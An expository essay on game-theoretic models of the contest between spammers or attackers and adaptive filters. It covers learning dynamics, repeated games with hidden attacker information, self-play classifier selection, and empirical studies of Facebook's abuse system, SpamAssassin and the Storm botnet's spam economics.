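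### Averages that converge while the players cycle

Under no-regret rules, too, average play converges in zero-sum games, though actual play may not. To see why the averages converge, suppose the catch rate over many rounds of the cue game averages c, and neither player's regret exceeds r. Then no fixed cue would have had a catch rate above c + r against the spammer's average play, and no fixed disguise would have held the rate below c − r against the filter's average play. If both players adopted their averages, neither could gain more than 2r by switching. As r shrinks to zero, the averages approach an equilibrium.

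*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies what the players do in the meantime when they use "follow the regularized leader", a large family of no-regret rules. Each player picks the mixed strategy that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a penalty for extreme strategies. In continuous time, the player's average regret falls in proportion to 1/t whatever the opponent does, which is faster than the usual t^(−1/2) for separate rounds.

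Despite this, the players don't converge if the game has an equilibrium in which both of them use every action. From almost every starting point, they return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The proof tracks how far each action's total payoff is ahead of the others':

1. A player's own current strategy doesn't affect what each of its actions would earn. It follows that a cloud of starting points keeps the same volume as play moves it around, so the cloud can't shrink to a single point.
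2. A certain measure of distance from the equilibrium never changes, which keeps the cloud within a bounded region.
3. By a theorem that Poincaré proved in 1890, almost every point in a bounded flow that preserves volume must keep returning close to its starting position.

In the cue game, let p be the probability that the filter watches A and q the probability that the spammer hides A. Under multiplicative weights, one of the best-known rules in the family, the constant quantity is

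−0.4 ln p − 0.6 ln(1 − p) − 0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This quantity is 1.346 at the equilibrium. If both players start at 50:50, it starts at 1.386 and stays there, so they circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

The players gradually abandon any action that no equilibrium uses, and may then cycle among the rest. They converge when the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. With cue C added, for example, the filter's strategy converges to watching C.

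We can therefore infer little about the current filter from a good average. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites examples in which averages converge while play is periodic, chaotic or moving steadily outwards. It also lists learning rules that bring the players to equilibrium in zero-sum games, including the extragradient and optimistic methods.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

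Two theorems show that no rule of certain kinds can lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Both are easy to overstate.

The first is a theorem from *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003). A rule for adjusting a player's strategy is uncoupled if it can depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Spammers and mail providers usually have to use such rules because neither knows the other's costs. The theorem covers deterministic rules in continuous time that respond smoothly to the current strategies and, near an equilibrium, pull the players back at a geometric rate. No uncoupled rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

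One of their two proofs uses a game with three players in a circle, each of whom has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 0.5. A small change to the third player's payoffs moves the first player's equilibrium probability to, for example, 0.51 and leaves the others at 0.5. A convergent rule must come to rest at this new equilibrium. But the first player can't see the third player's payoffs, so in the original game the first player must also stay at 0.51 whenever the others are at 0.5. The first player therefore has no tendency to return to 0.5, and by symmetry neither do the other two. For the equilibrium to attract play from every direction, the three players' tendencies would have to add up to a net pull inwards, but they add up to zero.

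The proof doesn't assume that players are rational or even trying to improve their payoffs, so ignorance of other players' payoffs is enough to prevent convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell contrast this with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that players who know their own payoffs and everyone's choices have enough information to be in equilibrium. That information doesn't guarantee that they will reach it. Uncoupled rules can still reach correlated equilibria.

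The restriction has no effect in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell state that convergent uncoupled rules exist for such games.

The second theorem, from Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, lets the rule use everyone's payoffs. It applies to deterministic rules, in continuous or discrete time, that meet these conditions:

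- The next strategies depend continuously on the current ones.
- Players who are at an equilibrium stay there.
- Some continuous measure of progress falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

According to the theorem, at least one game has no such rule. The example is a two-player game with three actions each, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole but the space of all strategies has none, so if every starting point flowed to the loop in the required way, the flow would shrink a solid space onto a ring. This is impossible, just as a rubber sheet can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

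Games with a loop of equilibria are rare, and for ordinary games with separate equilibria, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges. It calculates one equilibrium in advance and moves straight towards it. This is hardly learning, and finding the equilibrium may take exponential time. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that no computationally practical rule can converge in every game, unless a large class of apparently hard problems turns out to be easy.

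A version of the theorem for approximate equilibria covers a wider set of games, including all those close enough to the example, but it assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium. Neither version covers rules that use chance, such as jumping to random strategies until one is close to an equilibrium, which eventually works.

The theorem also doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games. Their equilibria always form a convex set, which can't be a loop because it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. Neither theorem therefore explains why the spam filter of 2004 or the linear classifier of Balcan and colleagues fails to settle. The linear classifier's game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium that a direct calculation can find, so the classifier fails to settle because of the way it retrains.

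### Making the latest strategy converge

Recent work on zero-sum games aims for last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies being played converge, not just their average. *The Harder Path* (2026) distinguishes this from a weaker goal called output convergence, in which a program must be able to output a near-equilibrium strategy at any time but may play a different one. Output convergence is enough for a provider that simulates both the filter and its attacker before releasing the filter, but not for a filter that learns on live mail.

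*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for making the strategies played converge when a rule guarantees only that their average does. The players play the running average of the rule's strategies. Each player then sees its actions' payoffs against the opponent's average, but the underlying rule requires their payoffs against the opponent's newest strategy. Because payoffs in these games are linear, a player can calculate the latter by subtraction. If an action catches 0.50 of the spam against the average of nine strategies and 0.48 against the average of ten, it would catch 10 × 0.48 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.30 against the tenth.

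With this method, players approach equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T after T rounds if they can see how every action would have done. The rate slows to about T^(−1/5) if they see only the payoff of the action they took (bandit feedback). *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) adapts the method to a wider range of strategy sets and reaches about T^(−1/4) with bandit feedback. The adapted method divides play into phases and keeps each player close to the running average throughout a phase, which gives enough observations to estimate the missing payoffs.

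At a convergence rate of T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes 10,000 times as many rounds. That would be too slow for a provider that retrains monthly, but a filter that updates after every message could complete 10,000 rounds in minutes.

A greater obstacle is that these guarantees assume both players follow the prescribed rule. Outside a simulation, a provider can't make spammers average their past strategies, and a spammer who prefers another rule may keep the filter changing indefinitely.

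## An attacker who knows something the defender does not

An attacker often knows something the defender doesn't, such as a flaw in a filter that the provider hasn't found. In a single round, the attacker uses it. Over many rounds, each use gives the defender evidence of what the attacker knows, so the attacker has to weigh the gain from an attack against the information it reveals. This tradeoff is the biggest difference between a repeated game and a string of single rounds.

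Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory in the early 1960s in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) recounts. In their basic model, chance picks one of several payoff tables before the first round, with probabilities that both players know. The same table applies in every round, but only one player, here the attacker, learns which it is. Each player sees what the other did, but the defender doesn't see the payoffs. The game is zero-sum, and both players care about the average payoff over a very long run.

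### Two routes

Suppose there are two routes into a system and only one works. Each is equally likely to be the working one, and only the attacker knows which it is. In every round the attacker tries one route and the defender guards one. An attack succeeds if the attacker tries the working route while the defender guards the other.

| Attacker's plan | Success in round 1 | Success in later rounds |
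|---|---|---|
| Always use the working route | 50% | 0% |
| Pick a route at random each time | 25% | 25% |

Attacking the route that works is the best plan if there is only one round. But over repeated rounds, it reveals that route to the defender, who then guards it forever. Choosing a route at random wastes half of the attacks on a route that the attacker knows will fail, but the defender learns nothing and can never do better than guess. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives the same game with the columns relabelled and shows that random choice is the attacker's best long-run plan.

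The general result starts from a simpler game in which the attacker ignores its secret. Let p be the defender's probability that route 1 works, and let u(p) be the value of a round in which the attacker's choice doesn't depend on which route really works. Trying route 1 then succeeds with probability p if the defender guards route 2, and trying route 2 succeeds with probability 1 − p if the defender guards route 1. The attacker does best by trying route 1 with probability 1 − p, which gives

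u(p) = p(1 − p)

At p = ½ this is 0.25. If the defender thinks route 1 works with probability 0.8, the attacker tries it 20% of the time and succeeds in 16% of rounds.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is cav u(p), the smallest concave function that is never below u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The function p(1 − p) is already concave, so cav u equals u and the attacker gains nothing in the long run from knowing the route.

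### Revealing part of a secret

When u isn't concave, the attacker should reveal something. Renault has an example with payoffs that could describe an attacker who wants a file from server A or server B. The defender thinks the two equally likely. The attacker has two methods, and the defender can guard either server or split the guard between them. The attacker's payoffs are:

| Target | Method | Defender guards B | Defender guards A | Defender splits the guard |
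|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Method 1 suits server A and method 2 suits server B. If the attacker always uses the method that suits the target, the defender can infer the target and guard it, which holds the attacker's payoff to 0. If the attacker ignores the target when choosing a method, the payoff is also 0, because the defender splits the guard between the servers and the payoffs of 2 and −2 cancel out.

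The attacker can get 1 per round by revealing part of what it knows. Before the first round, it picks the method that suits its target with probability ¾ and the other with probability ¼, then keeps to its choice for the whole game. A defender who sees method 1 believes the target is A with probability ¾. Guarding A then gives the attacker an average of ¼ × 4 = 1, splitting the guard gives ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1, and guarding B gives 3, so the defender can't hold the attacker below 1.

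The function u is 0 at p = ½ but 1 at both p = ¼ and p = ¾. The attacker's opening lottery moves the defender's belief from ½ to one of those two points. A lottery cannot change the average belief, but the attacker can produce any set of beliefs whose average equals the starting belief. The value is therefore the smallest concave function above u, each point of which is an average of points on u.

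The attacker can't do better than cav u in the long run. Whenever the attacker's choices depend on the secret, the defender's belief shifts. Because the belief has a limited range, these shifts must eventually shrink toward zero, and after that the attacker is hardly using the secret. Renault's proof uses this to bound how much more than cav u the attacker can get in a game of T rounds. In the route game, the excess is at most 1/√T, so the attacker averages at most 0.35 over 100 rounds and 0.26 over 10,000.

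### How to guard without guessing the plan

In the proof, the defender responds to its current belief, but it can't calculate that belief without knowing the attacker's strategy. An attempt on route 1 shows that route 1 works if the attacker always uses the working route, but gives no information if the attacker chooses at random. Guarding each route half the time doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can then use the working route every round and succeed half the time.

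Renault describes a strategy that avoids beliefs altogether, based on a theorem that Blackwell proved in 1956. In the route game it needs two scores. The score for route 1 is the share of past rounds in which the attacker tried route 1 while the defender guarded route 2. The score for route 2 is the reverse. The defender then follows these rules:

- If neither score is above 0.25, guard either route.
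- If one score is above 0.25, guard that route.
- If both are above 0.25, guard each with a probability in proportion to its excess.

With scores of 0.35 and 0.30, for example, the defender guards route 1 with probability ⅔. Blackwell's theorem implies that both scores end up at or below 0.25, to within an error that shrinks like 1/√T. The attacker's success rate is the score of the route that works, so the defender limits it to 25% without learning which route that is. The same theorem yields no-regret rules.

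### Who holds back

An attacker who expects the game to continue may therefore hold back its best method. If the attacker's discount factor is δ, using the working route at once is worth 0.5 in total, and choosing at random forever is worth 0.25/(1 − δ). Random choice is the better of the two if δ is above 0.5. An impatient attacker, or one who will attack only once, uses the working route immediately. An attacker who knows there will be ten rounds can choose at random in the first nine and use the working route in the last, for an average of 27.5%.

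A defender who retrains on past attacks therefore learns only from the methods that attackers were willing to reveal. Even during a long quiet period, attackers may still be holding back better ones. When an attack first appears may also depend more on the attacker's deadline than on when the attacker discovered it.

The result depends heavily on what the defender can see. In the route game, the defender never learns whether an unguarded attack worked. If the defender did learn this, the first unguarded attempt would reveal which route works, since a success would point to that route and a failure to the other. The attacker's long-run success would then fall to 0 whatever the attacker did. A data thief may leave no trace, but spam that gets through produces complaints, so I expect secrecy to last longer in theft than in spam. Attackers who share a secret also have less reason to protect it,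 because any one of them can give it away.

An attacker's secret may also go out of date. If chance picked a new working route before every round, the attacker would lose nothing by revealing the old one and could succeed half the time. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) discusses the intermediate case, in which the hidden state changes gradually at random. Renault proved that a long-run value still exists in this case, with a formula close to Aumann and Maschler's.

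When both players have private information, the long-run value may not exist. In an example that Renault takes from Mertens and Zamir (1971), one player can guarantee a payoff of at most −0.25 over all sufficiently long games, while the other can only guarantee to keep that payoff from exceeding 0. A game with a known number of rounds still has a value, and these values converge as the number of rounds grows. The gap matters when the players don't know how long the game will last, as is usually the case for a mail provider and a spammer.

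### Estimating an attacker's strength by self-play

In *Towards a Repeated Bayesian Stackelberg Game Model for Robustness Against Adversarial Learning*, Dasgupta and Collins (2017) of the US Naval Research Laboratory tried to build a working classifier around a repeated game of this kind. They objected that in earlier Bayesian games the learner (the defender) has to guess how likely each type of attacker is. A bad guess leads to a bad choice of classifier. They proposed that the learner estimate these probabilities by playing simulated games.

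Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, carried this out. An attacker's type is the strength of its attack, measured by how many characters it changes in a piece of text. The learner doesn't retrain during the game. It has several classifiers that it trained in advance, some of them hardened, meaning trained on altered text as well, and it chooses among them. For each classifier and each attack strength,

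learner's payoff = chance of a correct label × value of a correct label − cost of using the classifier

The learner averages this over its estimated probabilities of the attack strengths. The attacker's payoff is similar, with the chance of a wrong label in place of a correct one and a cost that depends on the strength of the attack. Before it has to classify real queries, the learner plays against a simulated attacker:

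1. The learner chooses probabilities for using its classifiers, based on its current estimate of the attack strengths.
2. The simulated attacker sees those probabilities, chooses a strength and sends a batch of ten queries.
3. The two keep taking turns until they reach a depth of 20 moves. The program then passes the payoffs back up the tree of moves to record which choices did well.
4. After each such trial, the learner updates its estimate. There are ten trials.

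The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples paths through the tree instead of exploring all of it. Dasgupta and colleagues tried two rules for choosing moves. One picks a best response in the Bayesian game, and the other, UCB, adds a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried.

They tested the method on Yelp reviews, which the classifiers had to label as positive or negative. The clean data comprised 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing. All three classifiers were neural networks that read text one character at a time. One was trained only on clean reviews, and the other two were hardened on 200,000 reviews with one or two characters changed. In each test, 98% of the queries had the same attack strength. With the UCB rule, the results were:

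| Characters changed | Accuracy, unhardened | Accuracy, hardened on 1 | Accuracy, hardened on 2 | Accuracy, self-play choice | How often self-play chose each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 44%, 29%, 27% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 40%, 24%, 36% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 24%, 25%, 51% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 40%, 20%, 40% |

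Dasgupta and colleagues say that self-play matches each attack with the classifier hardened for it. In these runs, it did so for clean text and for attacks that changed two characters. But against attacks that changed one character, the learner used the matching classifier least.

Accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of the most hardened classifier in the first three rows, and almost three points below it in the last. The most hardened classifier is the best or close to it in every row, so the only reason to use another is cost. *Adversarial Online Learning* (Collins and Dasgupta, 2020), a summary of the laboratory's project, claims that the method cut classification costs by 30–40% without reducing accuracy. But all three networks have the same design, so the hardened ones shouldn't take more computation to run, and the hardening is already done by the time the learner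 chooses. The savings would be more convincing for classifiers that differ in how much computation they take to run.

### Counting attacks or applying Bayes' rule

Dasgupta and colleagues compared two ways of updating the estimate after each trial. Fictitious play counts how often each attack strength followed a given classifier. If strength 2 followed the most hardened classifier in 10 of 40 cases, its estimated probability after that classifier is 0.25.

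The Bayesian update estimates the probability of each attack strength given the classifier. It starts from the learner's current probabilities and weights them by how often that classifier followed each strength. Suppose the learner assigns strengths 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, and the most hardened classifier followed strength 1 in 20% of cases and strength 2 in 60%. Given that classifier, the estimated probability of strength 2 is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

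To test the two methods, Dasgupta and colleagues drew the attacker's true probabilities at random and averaged over ten runs. Both estimates came within 5% of the true probabilities after about six trials, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Fictitious play settled sooner than the Bayesian update, but at a larger divergence. They attribute the Bayesian update's slower convergence to its more complex calculations.

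This shows that the learner can recover the probabilities built into a simulated attacker, but it can't show that the simulated attacker resembles a real one. A real defender would have to base the simulation on past attacks, and an attacker who holds back its best method controls what those attacks reveal.

Dasgupta and colleagues have their own doubts about Nash equilibrium because it assumes that players always behave rationally. A real attacker might be short-sighted and take the largest immediate gain, or might use weak, slow attacks to mislead the learner. They also think it unrealistic to assume that the attacker sees the learner's strategy. They suggest that an attacker could probably reverse engineer the classifiers but wouldn't know how often the learner used each one.

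The short-sighted attacker is the easier of the two to handle, because it uses its strongest profitable attack straight away and the learner can count it. The misleading attacker may still be rational. A weak attack can be a poor move in a single round but part of the best plan for a long game, as in the route game. Suppose an attacker changes one character for 90 rounds and three characters after that. A learner that counts all past attacks equally needs another 90 rounds before it estimates that the stronger attack is as likely as the weaker one. If it used the unhardened classifier in the meantime, its accuracy would be 68% instead of the available 75%.

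The laboratory later tried a strategy meant to exploit an attacker's departures from optimal play while limiting the risk of doing so. The limit is there because an attacker could depart from optimal play on purpose to turn the strategy against the defender. Collins and Dasgupta report that the strategy improved the defender's costs by 5–10% compared with the version based on Nash equilibrium, but they describe the results as preliminary.

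### A prior over the attacker's aims

When Brückner and colleagues built their Nash filters, they couldn't estimate ρ_a, the weight of the spammer's penalty for changing mail. A year later, Brückner co-wrote *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013), in which the defender is uncertain about such parameters. The defender is a learner that predicts a number instead of a label, and the attacker's aims conflict with the learner's but aren't exactly opposite to them. The learner has a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters of the attacker's goal, and plays a Bayesian equilibrium. The paper gives conditions under which exactly one such equilibrium exists, and compares it in experiments with the Nash strategy, a worst-case strategy and ordinary linear regression.

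Using the whole distribution can give a different answer from using its average. In the Nash filter, the attacker's change to an email is roughly proportional to 1/ρ_a, where ρ_a is the attacker's penalty. If ρ_a is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the average of 1/ρ_a is about 0.31. A defender who used the average penalty of 5 would expect 0.2 and underestimate the average change by about a third.

In the Bayesian game, the defender doesn't have to rely on a single guess about the attacker, and the game can still have a unique solution. But the defender needs a believable prior, and the attacker must play the equilibrium strategy calculated from that prior. The game also has only one round, so it cannot model an attacker who worries about what an attack will reveal. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) studies the same class of games using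 variational inequalities, the branch of mathematics to which the extragradient method belongs.

### Dropping common knowledge

Standard game theory treats payoffs and probabilities as common knowledge, so each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents try to conceal that information. In their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, the analyst advises only the defender and treats the attacker's choice as a random event to forecast.

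The defender forecasts the attacker's disguise by considering many possible attackers. In the spam experiments, the program drew 1,000 sets of values for the spammer's gain, the cost of adding a word, the tolerance for risk and the expected chance of being caught. It then found the best disguise for each simulated spammer. If 300 of the 1,000 would turn message x into message x′, the estimated probability of that disguise is 0.3. The filter uses these probabilities to weight the possible originals of each message. If the spammer's values were common knowledge, every weight would be 0 or 1, as in the attacker-aware filter of 2004.

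Naveiro and colleagues tested the method with a spammer who could add up to two words, on three collections of mail. To save time, the program sampled half as many originals as were possible for each message:

| Collection | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, risk analysis | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
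| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

The simulated spammer's real values were close to those the defender had imagined, so this test also used the attack the defender expected. The earlier test in which the spammer's beliefs varied is better evidence of robustness, but even there the spammer added words to improve the chance of delivery. Because adding a word takes so little effort, the filter gives very little weight to the possibility that spam arrives undisguised. That reduces false alarms, but it probably leaves a milder form of the 2004 filter's weakness against undisguised spam.

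Dropping the assumption of common knowledge also means giving up equilibrium. To predict a spammer, the defender must estimate what the spammer believes about the filter. That belief depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, and the chain has no natural end. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the point where the defender has no more information and assume a vague distribution. The defender can then choose sensibly given its own beliefs, but the spammer may not reply as predicted, and the method doesn't establish whether repeated replies would settle.

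The program is also slow, because it has to simulate the spammer's decision for every possible original of a message. If the spammer may add or remove any of n words, there are 2^n possible originals. Sampling half of them roughly halved the typical running time in the one-word test but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%.

Naveiro and colleagues leave repeated play for later work, but suggest that the defender could then use Bayesian updating to learn the spammer's payoffs from past attacks. A spammer who knew this could use only simple disguises for a few months, so that the defender would conclude that spammers didn't find elaborate ones worth using.

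## Abuse and spam filters in deployment

A company that runs a live filter faces many attackers at once, doesn't know what most of them earn, and can't replay a round to see how a different filter would have done. Its records therefore test the models less precisely than a simulation does. But they show how fast real attackers change tactics, which tactics disappear once filters detect them, and how little an attack has to earn for someone to keep running it.

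### Four phases at Facebook

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), describe the system that Facebook was using against phishing, fake accounts and spam. They divide the contest into a cycle of four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Who is in control | Facebook wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs unnoticed | Attacker | Shorter |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed the attack and is building a response | Attacker | Shorter |
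| Defense | The response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed yet | Facebook | Longer |
| Mutate | The attacker looks for a way around the response | Facebook | Longer |

According to Facebook, the cycle of attack and defense can repeat indefinitely. Rather than try to end it, Facebook aims to raise the attacker's costs and reduce their earnings with each round, until the attack is no longer profitable.

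User reports and software that detects unusual activity shorten the Attack phase, and tools for building classifiers quickly shorten the Detect phase. Facebook lengthens the Defense phase by hiding its response. A suspected phishing account can still see the messages it has sent, but the intended victims can't. This would also disrupt Lowd and Meek's query attacks, which need accurate feedback on whether each test message got through. An attacker who controls one of the receiving accounts could still check whether the messages arrived.

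To lengthen the Mutate phase, Facebook favours features that are hard for the attacker to change, even if others would be more accurate on current data. In one example, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts, and Facebook filtered the text. The phishers then added punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook responded by using user reports and the messages' source IP addresses, which forced the phishers to send through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world. Facebook stopped that attack, but similar ones "happen all the time".

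### Speed before accuracy

As of March 2011, the system made 25 billion checks a day, peaking at 650,000 a second. Checks took less than 50 milliseconds when a user had to wait for the result. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, a team of 30 people oversaw the system, which could act without their approval.

Simple features, such as counts of how often people had posted a link in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. More complex features of links and IP addresses took 5 to 10 seconds, and totals over a whole day's posts took up to a day. Engineers could add features and models while the system was running. Previously, adding a feature had meant writing new code and sending it to thousands of machines.

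Speed matters because phishing on a social network spreads through the accounts it captures. In one attack that Stein and colleagues plot hour by hour, the number of messages grew exponentially and the system detected the attack in hour 8. If the number of stolen accounts had doubled every hour, detection in hour 4 would have left the attacker with a sixteenth as many. Stein and colleagues therefore prefer a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Most of the models covered so far have no trade-off between speed and accuracy because the attack does the same damage in every round.

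These figures describe the system's workload and speed, and come from the company that ran it. Stein and colleagues give no overall catch rate and no comparison to support their belief that the system helped make Facebook "the safest place on the Internet". Facebook could measure part of the system's performance internally, though nobody outside the company could check the results. It could withhold a response from a small group of users and compare them with everyone else, for example to see whether people really rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted.

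### Disguises that died out and disguises that stayed

SpamAssassin is an open-source filter, so outsiders can study it more easily than a closed-source one. It runs hundreds of tests on each message, such as a search for misspellings of "Viagra", and adds up the scores of the tests that match. If the total passes a threshold, usually 5, it labels the message spam.

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb used these tests to follow spammers' techniques over time. They applied 495 tests to a public archive, with an average of 38,889 spam messages a month, and sorted the techniques by whether they died out. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the study on 169,274 messages that they had collected in South Africa between 2003 and 2007:

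| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (use falls to zero or nearly zero) | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Co-existence (use continues to the end of the study) | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex (use fluctuates or mixes the other patterns) | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

About half of the techniques died out in both studies, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. Under Irwin and Friedman's criteria, a technique can count as extinct even if it never appeared, and one missing from the final month can't count as co-existing. The studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, and only 383 of the 795 tests in the 3.1 series were still in the 3.2 series.

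Two of Pu and Webb's examples show the difference between the patterns. In 2003, spammers began using HTML tricks, such as putting an invisible tag in the middle of a suspicious word, and slowly gave them up from the end of that year. They kept using illegal characters in the subject line even though filters looked for them.

Pu and Webb thought that the HTML tricks had declined because filters had begun to detect them. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tested explanations of this kind by running six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Rules against the HTML tricks first appeared in the June 2004 release, which the researchers took as support for Pu and Webb's explanation. But the decline had begun about half a year earlier, so that release can't have started it, though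 other filters may have.

Across the whole set of rules, most techniques became less common after SpamAssassin began to detect them, but some spread:

| Technique | Release that first detected it | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| HTML with no plain-text version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
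| Illegal characters in subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Guerra and colleagues list the first four as extinct, which is a generous description of a technique still found in 18% of spam.

The patterns fit different meanings of settling. When a technique dies out, that part of the spammers' strategy has stopped changing, though perhaps only while filters keep looking for it. A technique that keeps a steady share of spam has settled in the weaker sense that its average use is stable, though individual spammers may still be taking it up and dropping it. Illegal subject characters don't quite meet even this weaker standard, since their use rose after detection and fell only after 2008. The complex pattern isn't settled in either sense.

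There is also slight evidence that the payoffs settled. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute that wasn't peer-reviewed, found that the filter's effectiveness stayed about the same over two years while both the spam and the filter changed. But new moves were clearly still available, since each of the five later releases that Guerra and colleagues studied added between 92 and 367 rules.

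### Old tricks that come back

SpamAssassin's developers also delete rules. The 2009 release added 92 and dropped 253. Deleting rules keeps the filter manageable, but it raises the same problem as in the 2004 simulation, where each new model no longer accounted for the words that spammers had used two rounds earlier.

Guerra and colleagues found signs of the same thing in real spam. Of the six releases, the one from January 2007 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007, after its release. Its share rose again in 2010. They suggest that spammers had gone back to the old tactics because the 2009 release no longer detected them well. If so, this is the 2004 cycle taking place over several years. But the data for 2010 cover only January and February, so the return could be a brief fluctuation.

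They also found a group of messages, about 11% of the total, that none of the six releases detected reliably. Most dated from before 2002. An earlier filter had probably driven the techniques in these messages almost out of use, and the developers then stopped looking for them. Guerra and colleagues recommend combining old filters with new ones, for much the same reason that Li and colleagues kept every past attack in their training data.

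The developers seem to have written rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total, so a spammer whose method stays rare may escape attention for years. None of the two-player models has this effect, because their single attacker's success doesn't depend on what other attackers send.

*Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) examined 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and concluded that the email spam business had become more erratic but wasn't dying. By the early 2010s, some reports were predicting its end because spam volumes were falling.

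### Twenty-eight sales

Spam survived good filters because it needed so few buyers. To find out how few, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated Storm, a botnet that was already sending spam. They ran eight of the machines that passed orders down to the computers doing the sending, and changed the links in the messages so that they led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Over 26 days, the campaign for an online pharmacy produced these results:

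| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

Kanich and colleagues counted the 28 visits to the purchase page as sales, although the copied site took no payments. These sales would have brought in $2,731.88. They estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day. Sent continuously at that rate, the spam would have earned roughly $3.5 million a year, with perhaps half going to the pharmacy.

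The spammer's profit can be written as:

profit per million emails = (sales per million × spammer's share of each sale) − cost of sending a million

In this campaign, the spammer's income comes to about $3.93 per million emails. Renting a botnet to send that many reportedly cost a little under $80, so a spammer paying that price would have lost money. Delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the spammer to break even. Kanich and colleagues infer that the people selling the drugs were probably the people running the Storm botnet, for whom sending cost much less.

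They conclude that spammers with such thin margins may be vulnerable to new defences. Suppose Storm's owners spent $3 to send a million emails and earned $3.93 from them. If better filters prevented a quarter of the sales, revenue would fall to $2.95 and the campaign would lose money. A defender can therefore end an attack while losing most of the individual rounds, as in the models where disguise becomes too costly.

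This works only if the spammer pays for each email. Kanich and colleagues think Storm's main expense may have been the wages of two or three good programmers, which would be the same however much spam it sent. Each extra email is then almost free, and the natural response to a better filter is to send more. They note that filters had pushed spammers in this direction. The amount of spam can therefore rise while profits fall, and a provider that judged its filter by the number of attempts would think it was losing. If profits fall so far that the business can no longer pay its programmers, the spam stops.

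A single provider also has limited control over the spammer's profit. Of the pharmacy messages sent to test accounts, 0.007% reached the inbox at Gmail, 0.002% at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. The campaign continued anyway, perhaps because many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection.

The game is also far from zero-sum. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) describes an anti-spam industry worth billions of dollars, while Storm's pharmacy campaign would have taken in a few million a year.

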